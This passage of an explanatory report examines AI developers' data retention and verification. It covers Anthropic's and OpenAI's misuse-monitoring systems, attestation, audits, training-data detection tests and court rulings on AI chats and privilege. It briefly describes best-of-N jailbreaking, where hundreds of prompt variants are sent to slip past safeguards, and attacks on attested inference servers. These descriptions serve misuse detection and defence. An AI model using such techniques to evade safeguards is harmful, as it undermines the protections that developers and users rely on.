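Most customers can't take a broken promise to a public court. Anthropic's commercial terms and OpenAI's 2025 agreement both send disputes to private, binding arbitration, so other customers may never learn of a breach that one customer proves. Regulators are in a better position. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that make deceptive statements to consumers without proving that they meant to deceive anyone. This matters for AI tools because carelessness seems to explain many hidden data flows.

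To build such a case against an AI developer, a regulator would need a specific statement, evidence that the developer's practice contradicted it, and a reason to think it influenced people's choices. Grok Build comes close to meeting these requirements, because cereblab's capture contradicts xAI's reported marketing claim that no code reached its servers during a session. The capture identifies the program version, and anyone choosing a coding agent would care whether it sends their code to the developer. A regulator would still have to establish exactly what xAI said, when, and whether customers saw it.

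The "Improve the model" setting would make a weaker case, because captured traffic can't show whether xAI trained on the data. A regulator could demand internal records, but it would first need grounds to open an investigation, and outsiders can rarely supply them for anything that happens after the data is sent. The complaint about Comet falls in between. Even if a test confirmed the allegations, the two sides could still dispute whether Perplexity's phrase "only when necessary" covered suggested prompts.

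Vague wording is therefore safer for a developer than a precise promise. JetBrains' catch-all about information that "may be necessary" for context would be hard to disprove. If regulators act only against precise promises that turn out to be false, careful companies will promise less. European law partly addresses this by requiring companies to be transparent and fair whatever they have promised. Christakis cites a report by European regulators on ChatGPT to argue that a developer can't meet this duty by warning users not to share sensitive information while offering a product that encourages them to share it.

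## Can developers detect misuse without keeping customers' data?

In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) on its strongest models because it wanted to search stored conversations for misuse that no single request would reveal. Customers had chosen ZDR so that their conversations would not be stored. By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced a system meant to meet both needs, mainly by leaving the stored text with the customer.

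Some misuse is hard to spot from a single request. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in a later conversation about remote access or what security tools can detect. The company's own security staff could ask either question, but the combination is more worrying. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Requests made with a stolen access key also look ordinary one at a time, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

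### How weak clues add up

An invented example shows how much the number of requests matters. Suppose that one account in a million belongs to an attacker, and that attackers are three times as likely as ordinary users to make a certain kind of request, such as a question about network security. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing some evidence are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. One such request therefore raises the odds that the account belongs to an attacker from 1 in a million to 3 in a million, and nobody would act on that. After ten such requests, the odds are

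(1 / 1,000,000) × 3¹⁰ = 59,049 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.06,

or about 6 to 100. A developer that judged each request separately and then forgot it would never get past 3 in a million.

Suppose a developer has one attacker among a million ordinary accounts. It looks at ten requests from each account and flags the account if all ten are of a suspicious kind. If 90% of the attacker's requests are of that kind and 30% of an ordinary user's are, the rule will flag about six ordinary accounts (0.3¹⁰ ≈ 5.9 in a million) and have about a 35% chance of catching the attacker (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The odds that a flagged account belongs to the attacker are therefore about 6 to 100, or about 17 innocent accounts for every attacker. Most of the time, the developer would have about six innocent customers to investigate and would miss the attacker.

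The calculation assumes that requests from a given kind of user are independent, so one request doesn't make the next more likely. Real requests aren't independent, because a consultant hired to test a company's defences will ask one question about network security and then nine more. If each request after the first raised the odds by a factor of only 1.2, ten requests would bring them to about 15 in a million.

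Security professionals also add false alarms. If one ordinary account in 10,000 belongs to a professional who asks such questions as often as an attacker does, the rule will flag about 35 professionals as well as the original six. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts would then belong to an attacker. Usually someone has to read the conversations to tell the professionals from the attackers, so it matters a great deal who that person works for.

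In principle, a developer could keep a running score for each account without storing any text. It could triple the score after each suspicious request, then delete the request. Anthropic already keeps its safety classifiers' results for zero data retention (ZDR) customers, so this would be a small step. But a running score works only if the developer can judge each request by itself. Houze's two questions matter as a pair, and a best-of-N attack is recognizable by its hundreds of similar prompts. Stored text also lets a developer search past traffic for a newly discovered type of attack.

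Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, similarly argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. He says the real disagreement is therefore over how much of the original text a developer needs beyond the signals it derives from that text.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required prompts and answers on its "Covered Models" to be stored for 30 days, beginning with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The rule also applies when a customer buys access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It changed nothing for consumers, because Anthropic was already storing their conversations. Organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) could keep it for older models, but to use a Covered Model they had to turn on retention in at least one workspace. On Microsoft's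 cloud, they needed a separate subscription.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. If the automated systems flag something, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't change. Anthropic says it didn't introduce the retention rule to train on the text.

Anthropic promises to delete the text after 30 days, but it describes the exception in two ways. The June version of *Covered Models* exempts conversations that are "subject to a safety investigation" or that the law requires Anthropic to keep. The article on retention practices exempts anything the automated systems have flagged, which is a much easier condition to meet. Flagged text then falls under Anthropic's usual two-year limit. In the invented example, most people whose conversations Anthropic kept for longer would be innocent.

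### Why customers objected

According to Willing, companies in finance, health care and law found the models hard to adopt, and Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them. She cites the GDPR as one reason, but that law doesn't forbid a supplier to store data for 30 days, and customers described more practical obstacles to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that when a company adds a supplier to the list of those holding its data, it has to notify its customers and update their contracts. Some of the material, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports, is also subject to rules about who may see it. The company's staff have clearance to read it, but a reviewer at Anthropic doesn't.

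Some organisations didn't want a copy of their data to exist, whoever reviewed it. Anthropic's own account treats storage as a separate concern, so Help Net Security oversimplifies a little when it concludes that customers objected to the reviewer and never to review itself. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* recounts that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI models, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions. Even a perfectly discreet human reviewer wouldn't have solved that problem, because the value of those questions depends on no AI developer having them.

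Other companies were also becoming more cautious. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* relays a report that attributes the restrictions partly to worry about customers' intellectual property. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, describes companies turning to open models to guarantee control of their data.

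In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". It still called the rule "essential" for detecting sophisticated attacks that span many requests. OpenAI announced a different approach the following week.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On August 19, OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) on its most capable models and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's existing checks for ZDR customers looked at each interaction separately. The new system looks for patterns across related interactions, so the text has to be stored somewhere temporarily.

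OpenAI described two places to keep the text that its software checks for misuse. For customers with zero data retention (ZDR), the text stays on infrastructure that the customer controls, and the software runs there. OpenAI was also developing an option in which it stores the text, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have. In both cases, if the software finds a problem, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only the alert's category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can share the relevant conversations in an appeal.

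Appeals may be the weakest part of this design. A law firm whose lawyers research cybercrime for a client could easily set off an alert, and professional secrecy might prevent the firm from showing OpenAI the conversations that would clear it. OpenAI would then have to decide based on a category and a severity score. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali lists appeals among the challenges of such systems, along with incidents and software updates.

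OpenAI began rolling the system out on September 22, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. By November, OpenAI's documentation listed two versions. "ZDR with Private Safety Processing" requires the customer to provide the storage. "Private Retention with Private Safety Processing" keeps encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure and excludes them from human review unless the law requires it. OpenAI reserves the right to tell a ZDR customer in writing that a particular model is available only under the second version, so a customer can lose ZDR without doing anything wrong.

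The Private Retention documentation also mentions keeping flagged content and "a sample of requests" for automated review. Sampling is better for privacy but makes weak patterns harder to find. If none of the ten requests in the example is suspicious enough on its own for OpenAI to flag, and the sample includes two of them, the odds of misuse reach only 9 in a million.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

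Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its rule one day after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic confirmed the change on September 1, when it introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a system it had designed with more than 100 large customers. EFS offers three options that customers can turn on separately:

- The customer keeps the stored text in its own cloud account, such as Amazon S3, and pays the cloud company for the storage. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS.
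- The customer manages the encryption keys.
- Anthropic's software reviews the text without any review by Anthropic's staff, and alerts go straight to the customer.

Because the options are separate, a customer that moves the storage but leaves automated-only review off may still be letting Anthropic's reviewers read flagged text. The announcement doesn't make this clear, so it would be sensible to ask.

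| Arrangement | Where the stored text is | Encryption keys | What the developer learns | Who reads flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud company | Customer's keys optional | Can examine the full text | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| EFS, all options on | Customer's cloud account | Customer's | Not specified | Customer's staff |
| OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Customer's infrastructure | Customer controls the storage | Category and severity of alerts | Customer's staff |
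| OpenAI's Private Retention | OpenAI | Customer's, in the August preview | Category and severity of alerts | Nobody at OpenAI unless the law requires it |

Zero data retention (ZDR) covers only what the developer keeps. Under both companies' systems, an organisation with ZDR now has a store of its staff's conversations that it didn't have before.

Anthropic explains that a customer-managed encryption key sits in the customer's account with a cloud provider, and Anthropic's systems use it to encrypt data. The provider logs every operation with the key, so the customer can see when Anthropic's systems use it and should be able to cut them off by withdrawing it. But the software has to decrypt the text to look for misuse, so the key doesn't keep the text secret from the software. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* draws the relevant distinction between what a developer's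 employees can see and what its systems can see.

### What the companies haven't explained

Anthropic says EFS analyses a "rolling window" of traffic but doesn't say how long the window is. Help Net Security notes that the length matters for judging what an attacker could hide by spreading requests out, and that Anthropic has never argued for 30 days in particular. Reports disagree about whether 30 days still applies. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* says customers will have to keep the text for 30 days, while The Stack says they can follow their own retention policies. Anthropic's announcement doesn't make clear which is correct. If customers could keep the text for only one day, the system would lose most of its purpose.

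The announcement also leaves out what Anthropic learns when its software raises an alert. If Anthropic learns nothing, it can't stop an attack that the customer ignores. If it gets a label, as OpenAI does, customers should know which labels exist. When the comparison appeared in September, neither company had published its criteria for misuse or an independent audit of its design. OpenAI has since released a technical white paper on its system.

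It is also unclear whether the software can compare records belonging to different customers. Both companies justify monitoring partly by pointing to attackers who use several accounts. An attacker could use API keys stolen from ten companies and send one suspicious request through each. If each customer's records are stored separately under different encryption keys, each company's records would contain only one such request, with odds of 3 in a million. Neither announcement explains how the system would catch this. Sharing scores between customers without sharing text might work, though the scores would also be data about each customer's staff.

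### What was available, and when

Sources disagree about whether customers could use Fable models without retention before EFS arrived. Some of the confusion comes from Anthropic's *Covered Models*, whose November version says that ZDR is not available wherever customers can use these models, then offers it to some customers further down the page. The dates resolve most of the conflict:

- From June 9 until the end of August, the answer was no. Anthropic's page listed no exception for any customer.
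- From September 1, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR until EFS was ready for them. Anthropic later added Fable 5.2, which it released in November. The customer can use this option only for its own internal business applications, and Anthropic can change or withdraw it.
- The offer doesn't mention the Mythos models, so the headline of Willing's article, which says that Anthropic dropped the requirement for "Mythos and Fable 5.1", goes too far.

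Everyone else's data is still kept for 30 days. Anthropic is releasing EFS in phases, and its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that filling in the application form doesn't guarantee access. Neither company's new system covers consumer plans, so a lawyer working alone on a personal subscription gets none of these protections.

### Who should hold the evidence?

The best argument for letting the developer keep the text is that the customer may be the wrong one to check the alerts. If a criminal group set up a company and got approval, EFS would send the alerts about the group's attacks to the group itself. A dishonest employee in the customer's security team could also dismiss alerts about their own activity. Gogia, speaking before Anthropic announced EFS, said Anthropic and OpenAI differed over who holds the case. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate, while OpenAI wanted the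 customer to hold the case and the developer to hold the alert.

OpenAI can still get the content when it thinks an alert is serious enough. Its "Safety Retention" clause lets it make models ineligible for ZDR for a specific customer if this is "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". It can then store content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. In August, OpenAI had said that its staff don't get access to customers' content even when the system flags it. That is compatible with the clause, because OpenAI takes the customer off ZDR first, but a customer who read only the August announcement would be surprised.

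The clause is still a reasonable compromise. It applies to particular customers and flagged content, and OpenAI must give the customer written notice in advance, so a bank could stop using the model before anyone read its conversations. But the notice would also warn a criminal customer. And the clause doesn't define "severe risk activity", so customers have to trust OpenAI to judge when to use it.

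Customers' best argument against storage by the developer is that nobody can steal, demand or misuse a record that doesn't exist. When the court in the *New York Times* copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats in 2025, OpenAI said that zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers were unaffected because it had never stored their data. Access controls are weaker protection. Anthropic's tamper-proof log, for example, would show who had read a conversation only after they had done so.

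Storing the text with the customer keeps only part of this advantage. The developer no longer holds the text, but the customer's opponents in a lawsuit could presumably ask for records in its cloud account, just as they ask for its email. Neither company has addressed whether someone suing the developer could obtain those records. A customer that has never kept its staff's prompts would also need rules about who can read them and enough people to handle the alerts.

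The evidence that storage is necessary is also weak. Anthropic refers to "substantial evidence of attempted misuse", including cases involving stolen credentials, but does not say in its announcement how many attacks it found only because it had kept the text. About two weeks after calling retention "essential", it let eligible customers go without it while they waited for EFS. Anthropic could reply that it chose organisations it knew, limited them to internal uses, and still checks every request with real-time classifiers. That is a good reply, but it suggests that the case for storing text is strongest for customers the developer knows least about, and weak for a hospital or bank it has already vetted.

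## Can customers check what happens after their data arrives?

A traffic capture ends at the developer's server, so it can't show whether the developer stored a prompt, read it or trained a model on it. The source code that xAI and Z.ai published after their upload scandals helps customers check only the client. To check what happens after the data arrives, a customer needs proof from the server, an outside auditor with access to it, or indirect tests of the model.

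### What published code shows

Published source code reliably shows what an installed program does only if the program was built from it. A reproducible build lets outsiders check this. The developer publishes the source with the exact compiler version and settings, and removes anything that changes between builds, such as the build time or folder name. Anyone who repeats the build then gets an identical file and can compare its hash with that of the installed program. A match means that the program came from that source, assuming the compiler wasn't tampered with. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because even one leftover timestamp changes the hash.

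Even a perfect match doesn't show what happens on the server. Grok Build's client would look the same whether xAI deleted an uploaded project within a minute or kept it for ten years. Publishing the server's code doesn't settle the matter either, because someone who reads the code can still be wrong about what the server does. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) examines the system that runs Apple's larger AI models. Apple's public source includes a check on the signature of an access token, but when the researchers overwrote the signature with zeros, Apple's servers still accepted the token. This didn't expose anyone's data.

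### How a server can prove which program it runs

Attestation addresses this problem. *πCreds* (2026) explains that the manufacturer puts a signing key in the processor, and that the processor signs its output together with a measurement (in effect a hash) of the code it has loaded. The code runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from its administrators.

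Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which it introduced in 2024, is the best-documented example. An iPhone or Mac uses it for requests that are too demanding for the device. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a process that works roughly like this:

1. Apple enters the measurement of each server release in a public log, from which it can't remove an entry without detection.
2. The server starts up. Its security chip allows only code that Apple has signed, and it holds a decryption key that nobody can copy out.
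3. A device that needs the service receives the certificates of a small group of servers. It rejects any server whose measurement doesn't match a release in the log.
4. The device encrypts the request so that only the remaining servers can read it. Apple's other equipment passes the request along without being able to decrypt it.
5. A relay run by another company hides the device's internet address, which makes it hard to steer one person's requests to a particular machine.
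6. The server decrypts the request, answers it and deletes it. The server has no remote login for administrators and no general logging, and each restart destroys the keys to its data storage.

If no server passes the check in step 3, the device sends nothing. This check happens before any data leaves, whereas a contract gives the customer a remedy after the developer has broken it.

Smaller companies can build the same kind of check. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes a journal app that can send work to a model on Microsoft's cloud. Before the app sends even a login credential, it verifies AMD's signature on the processor's report, along with a signed statement of what the machine booted and evidence from the NVIDIA graphics chip. If any check fails, the app sends nothing and doesn't fall back to another service. The accepted values are part of the open-source client,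 so the company can't change them without releasing a new version that everyone can see. Published client code is especially useful here because the code that decides whether to trust the server runs on the user's side.

Attestation proves only which program is running. A program that stores every prompt, or sends out alerts as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing does, would still have a valid attestation, so someone has to read the program to find out what it does with the data. Apple publishes the software images for this purpose, but it allows itself up to 90 days after the log entry to do so, and a harmful release could run for some time before outsiders could inspect it.

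### Google's version, and Apple's move to Google's data centres

Google introduced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in 2025. The company says the system lets Google's AI features use its most capable Gemini models in the cloud. According to Google's technical brief, only attested workloads run on the servers, administrators have no access to them, and the servers verify one another before exchanging user data.

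Outsiders can inspect much less of Google's system than of Apple's. *OpenPcc* (2026) notes that Google's implementation is closed source and that the company provides no program file to examine. Google did commission an outside review, on which ten consultants spent 100 person-days, according to NCC Group (2025). The review covered the design, the encrypted channels and Google's own chips, but not the platform built on AMD processors or the phone apps that use the system. An auditor would have to examine those apps to find out whether a phone refuses to send data to an unverified server.

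In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA and Intel chips. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all the software there too, and Apple devices will trust only software Apple has approved. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview period, so the early service lacked some of them.

### Where the proof can fail

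Attestation moves trust from the developer to whoever controls the signing keys, which for Apple's original system is largely Apple. The security firm Trail of Bits objected in *PCC* (2024) that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". A dishonest Apple could presumably certify a server as something it wasn't. The Google-hosted version is better on this point. Its attestation depends on at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data if compromised, and Apple keeps a tamper-evident ledger of all the hardware in the fleet.

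Anyone with physical access to the machine is a greater threat, because they can place a device between the processor and its memory and use it to extract the attestation key. *πCreds* calls this attack practical and says that it "completely invalidates attestation guarantees", yet chip makers' security promises exclude physical attacks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that customers still have to trust the cloud company to guard the hardware. Attestation therefore protects well against routine logging, curious staff and remote administrators, but less well against a data centre owner willing to tamper with the machines. Customers worried about the developer itself are better off if a different company houses the servers.

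Apple tries to defend against physical attacks by photographing the components of each server at high resolution before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors the later checks. Because the system spreads requests across servers without knowing who sent them, an attacker who broke into one server shouldn't be able to target a specific user. Dittmar and colleagues found that the client follows Apple's published protocol, but that the server handling a request could use a value stored with the access tokens to tell which requests belong together. They were also able to use some one-time tokens several times. Both behaviors deviate from the design, but neither lets outsiders read requests.

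In practice, the failures so far have been more ordinary. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes three cases among companies that sell attested access to AI models:

- Phala had a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. Attackers also got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the protected hardware.
- NEAR AI's hardware worked correctly, but the attested program had a flaw. In November 2026 an attacker reached an administrative function that NEAR AI had left without a password, and ran malicious code. A volunteer review had noted the missing password in August but had missed the other two steps of the attack.
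- Venice passed along the key for encrypting the model's answers outside the encryption. Someone inside Venice could have substituted their own key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews had missed this, including one by Miller.

Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software involved, so these companies aren't a fair guide to what Apple or Google can achieve. But they show that someone has to check the whole system, including any reseller in between. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) argue that even good hardware offers less privacy than end-to-end encrypted messaging, which keeps the content from everyone but the participants.

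### Can customers get a leading model this way?

Most customers still cannot check what happens after their data arrives. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found no attested inference in the APIs of Google, Amazon, Anthropic or OpenAI as of September. Anthropic has published a technical approach, but *OpenPcc* describes it as a high-level overview with no deployable implementation. Google's system serves Google's own features.

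OpenAI has come closest with Private Inference, which it began testing with a small group of business customers on November 25, 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that prompts and answers stay encrypted except inside attested hardware, and that OpenAI is adding capacity for a wider release but has not set a date. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026) describes this as a shift from promising not to look at customers' data to being unable to look. That description will be fair only if outsiders can inspect the software, as they can with Apple's.

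Customers willing to use other models have more options. Microsoft's cloud offers a model endpoint with a public policy listing the approved versions of the model, software and system prompt, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). Cohere, a Canadian developer, added confidential computing to its Model Vault in September 2026. Cohere plans to publish the full serving software so that auditors can verify that the software doesn't log or leak data, according to Kerner's *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (2026).

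*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that encrypting the link between processor and graphics chip slows a model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7%, and one with 70 billion by close to zero, so speed isn't a good reason for the delay.

### What an audit certificate covers

Customers of the leading developers therefore depend mostly on audit reports. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm always examines security, but the developer chooses whether to add confidentiality and privacy. For a Type 1 report, the firm assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, it also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year. Before relying on a report, a customer should check its type, its period, the products it covers and any exceptions the auditor recorded.

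ISO 42001 is less relevant to what happens to customers' data. The standard covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly follow-up visits. An auditor could reasonably certify a company that keeps prompts for five years, provided it manages this properly.

Neither kind of audit can confirm what happened to one customer's data, partly because auditors usually test a sample. If a deletion job fails 1% of the time and an auditor examines 25 jobs from the past year, the chance that all 25 worked is 0.99²⁵, or about 78%. The auditor would probably find nothing wrong, and a customer whose data survived would still receive a clean report. Even a deletion process that never fails may leave a particular conversation in storage, because developers make exceptions for flagged text.

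No outsider can prove that every copy of a file is gone, which is why xAI's promise to delete its uploads was hard to check. An investigator can search the storage, backups and access logs that the company discloses, but not copies that nobody mentions. Holding the encryption key gives a customer the closest thing to proof. Destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including forgotten backups, but any text that the developer's software copied after decrypting it would remain readable.

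### Testing whether a model learned your text

Customers can also look for traces of their data in the developer's models. An auditor can generate 1,000 similar random phrases, pick one at random, and plant it in a conversation as a canary. If a later model gives that phrase a higher probability than the other 999, the auditor has strong evidence that the model was trained on data from the conversation. Without such training, this would happen by chance only once in 1,000 times. Asking the model to complete the phrase is a cruder test.

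Customers can test the training setting by planting one phrase in an account with training turned off and a different phrase in an account that allows it. If the model learns only the second phrase, the setting probably works. If it learns neither, the test is inconclusive.

Membership inference tries to do the same for text that nobody prepared in advance. Models tend to be more confident about text they trained on, and the method relies on this. Researchers can train comparison models with and without a particular record, then see which group the target model resembles. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) avoids training any models. For models fine-tuned on a smaller dataset, it compares the probabilities from the fine-tuned model with those from the original, concentrating on words the model predicts wrongly. This requires access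 to both models' probabilities, which ordinary chatbot users don't have. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) is designed for customers who can see only a model's answers.

These tests perform poorly on large models. In 2024, Duan and colleagues found that membership inference barely beat random guessing in most of their experiments. In 2025, Hayes and colleagues tried stronger attacks on models with up to a billion parameters, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the chance that a test scores a random text from the training data higher than a random text from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

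Much of the difficulty comes from the size of the models and their training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that developers train larger models on more data and repeat it fewer times, so each text leaves a fainter trace. Some researchers therefore combine these faint signals by testing whole datasets, which would suit a publisher with a million articles better than a lawyer with one sensitive memo. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a developer may also train on a paraphrase that keeps the sensitive information but no longer matches the original text. A test that relies on planted random phrases could also fail because the developer filtered them out as junk or has not yet released the model trained on them.

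A negative result is weak evidence that the developer did not train on a text. Suppose a test detects 10% of the texts a model trained on and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If a customer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer trained on a text, a positive result raises this to about 91% (0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01)), but a negative result lowers it only to about 48% (0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99)).

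Planted secrets can also reveal that someone read a prompt. Miller describes a campaign in which the security researcher HD Moore put fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. Afterwards OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, disconnected three of them. Use of a planted secret is strong evidence of a breach or misuse, though it doesn't identify the culprit by itself. The method can also miss a theft, since a careful thief might never try the secret.

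### Running the model yourself

An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines does not need to know what a developer's server does. The audit is also much easier because none of the user's text has to leave the machine, so a canary anywhere in outgoing traffic is evidence of a problem.

The model file doesn't send anything by itself, but the program that runs it might. vLLM, a popular program for serving open models, has collected anonymous usage data by default, though users can turn this off. An editor or agent may send its own telemetry even when it uses a local model, and an agent that searches the web sends its search terms to the search company. Usage reports are minor compared with uploads of whole files, but an auditor can't assume that a tool with a local model sends only usage reports.

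Disconnecting the machine from the network quickly tests whether a model runs locally. If the tool still answers, it isn't relying on a remote model for that task. But the tool may store reports or files and send them when the connection returns, much as ZCode kept retrying its failed upload. A lasting solution is a firewall rule that blocks all outgoing connections except those the work needs, together with a capture of the traffic the rule allows.

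Users should also check that a feature advertised as running on the device always does so. On the Macs that Dittmar and colleagues tested, Apple's software proofread text locally but sent it to Private Cloud Compute for summaries. It chose between the two without notifying the user and had no setting to allow only local models.

To run a model locally, an organisation must secure the machine and buy hardware powerful enough for the model, and it can't use models whose developers don't publish the weights. It also has to trust the model's maker not to have tampered with it. jer and extro's company would prefer its customers to run everything locally, but offers a cloud service because some customers' computers are too old for even a small model.

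## What follows for work that must stay confidential?

Sending a prompt to a developer's server can be harmless in one line of work and unlawful in another. In American privilege cases, the outcome can depend on whether the client could expect the developer to keep the text confidential. For a hospital, it matters whether a contract covered the developer before the text arrived. Government buyers have begun to protect records of how staff use a tool as well as the text itself. A company with a trade secret may have to show that it guarded it carefully.

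### Lawyers and their clients

The American Bar Association published its main guidance on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, in July 2024. Because lawyers must keep information about a client's case confidential, before entering it into an AI tool they should find out who might see it, either by reading the terms and privacy policy or by asking someone who understands them. If the tool learns from what users enter, the lawyer needs the client's informed consent, and a stock sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough. This is the strictest requirement, but it concerns training, which business contracts usually rule out. Retention and access fall under the general duty to assess the risk. The opinion is advisory, and the states set the binding rules.

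Clients don't have these duties, but they can damage their own cases. In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York ruled on about 31 documents that the FBI had seized from the home of Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million (Rakoff, 2026). After receiving a grand jury subpoena, Heppner had used Claude to write reports on his possible defence. His lawyers had not asked him to, but he later shared the reports with them.

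Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff found at least two of these three elements missing:

- Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough by itself to defeat the claim.
- The chats were not confidential. Heppner had accepted a privacy policy under which Anthropic collects prompts and answers, uses them for training, and may disclose them to third parties, including regulators, even without a subpoena.
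- Heppner was not seeking legal advice from a lawyer. Rakoff called this a closer question. If the lawyers had directed him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent, as an accountant or other professional can.

Heppner also relied on the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Rakoff rejected this argument because Heppner had written the reports on his own initiative and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy.

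The developer's terms matter to the second reason. Confidentiality depends on what the client could reasonably expect when he typed, so it was enough that Anthropic had reserved the right to read chats and pass them on. Rakoff needed no evidence that anyone had done so. A contract without those rights might have helped Heppner, but an access log showing that nobody had looked at his chats would not have. Training is the weakest part of this reasoning, because Rakoff cited the February 2025 policy, from a time when Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if users had opted in. Zero data retention (ZDR) wouldn't have kept the documents from the FBI, since the agents found them in Heppner's home.

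Rakoff held that neither protection had ever applied to the documents, so the ruling is narrower than some summaries suggest. NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, for example, describes it as a waiver of both. Rakoff discussed waiver only in a footnote, about privileged information that Heppner had received from the lawyers and typed into Claude. That footnote is more worrying for law firms than the main ruling. When a lawyer pastes a privileged memo into a chatbot, the memo is already privileged, so the dispute would be about whether the developer's terms destroyed its confidentiality.

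Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) rejects the claim that using AI automatically waives privilege. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists open questions, including a lawyer's own use of AI, non-public tools, and developers with different privacy policies.

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and ask whether a defendant who uses an AI translator would lose the privilege too. Email raises a similar problem, because courts generally accept that clients can email their lawyers without losing the privilege, even though the email company stores the messages and may have to hand them over. Rakoff considered a comparison with cloud word processors and answered that using one doesn't make a document privileged. That is true, but it doesn't explain why using one would make a privileged document lose its protection.

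Other courts have been more protective. A week before Rakoff's written opinion, a federal court in Michigan held in *Warner* that the ChatGPT material of a litigant without a lawyer was protected. The court reasoned that people lose work product protection by disclosing material to an opponent, and that ChatGPT is not an opponent. The two rulings are partly compatible, because someone without a lawyer has to prepare her own case. But Rakoff also rejected an earlier New York decision that had protected material a litigant prepared without a lawyer's direction, so the courts do disagree. *התייעצתם עם AI לפני שפניתם לעו"ד. תצטרכו לחשוף את השיחה?* (Gil, 2026) reports that a Texas court also protected a ChatGPT consultation, in a commercial dispute.

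An AI agent can read confidential files without the user pasting anything. Alan Tillman, who is defending himself in a trademark case against Airbnb, gave Codex access to Airbnb's confidential files. The court's protective order, which governs how each side handles the other's documents, required him to certify safeguards on deletion, access and security before using AI on those documents. Tillman argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive, according to Robinson (2026) in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*. On December 2, 2026, Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that giving the agent access counted as submission.

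Tillman was wrong about at least one document. He conceded that Codex had reviewed an expert report, and Codex ordinarily reviews a file by sending its text to OpenAI. He may have been right about any files that Codex never opened. Whether the agent had access to a file is still a sensible test for a court, because Airbnb had no practical way to learn which files Codex had opened. Lawyers who let a cloud agent work in a case folder should assume that every file in it has been sent to the developer.

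### Patient records

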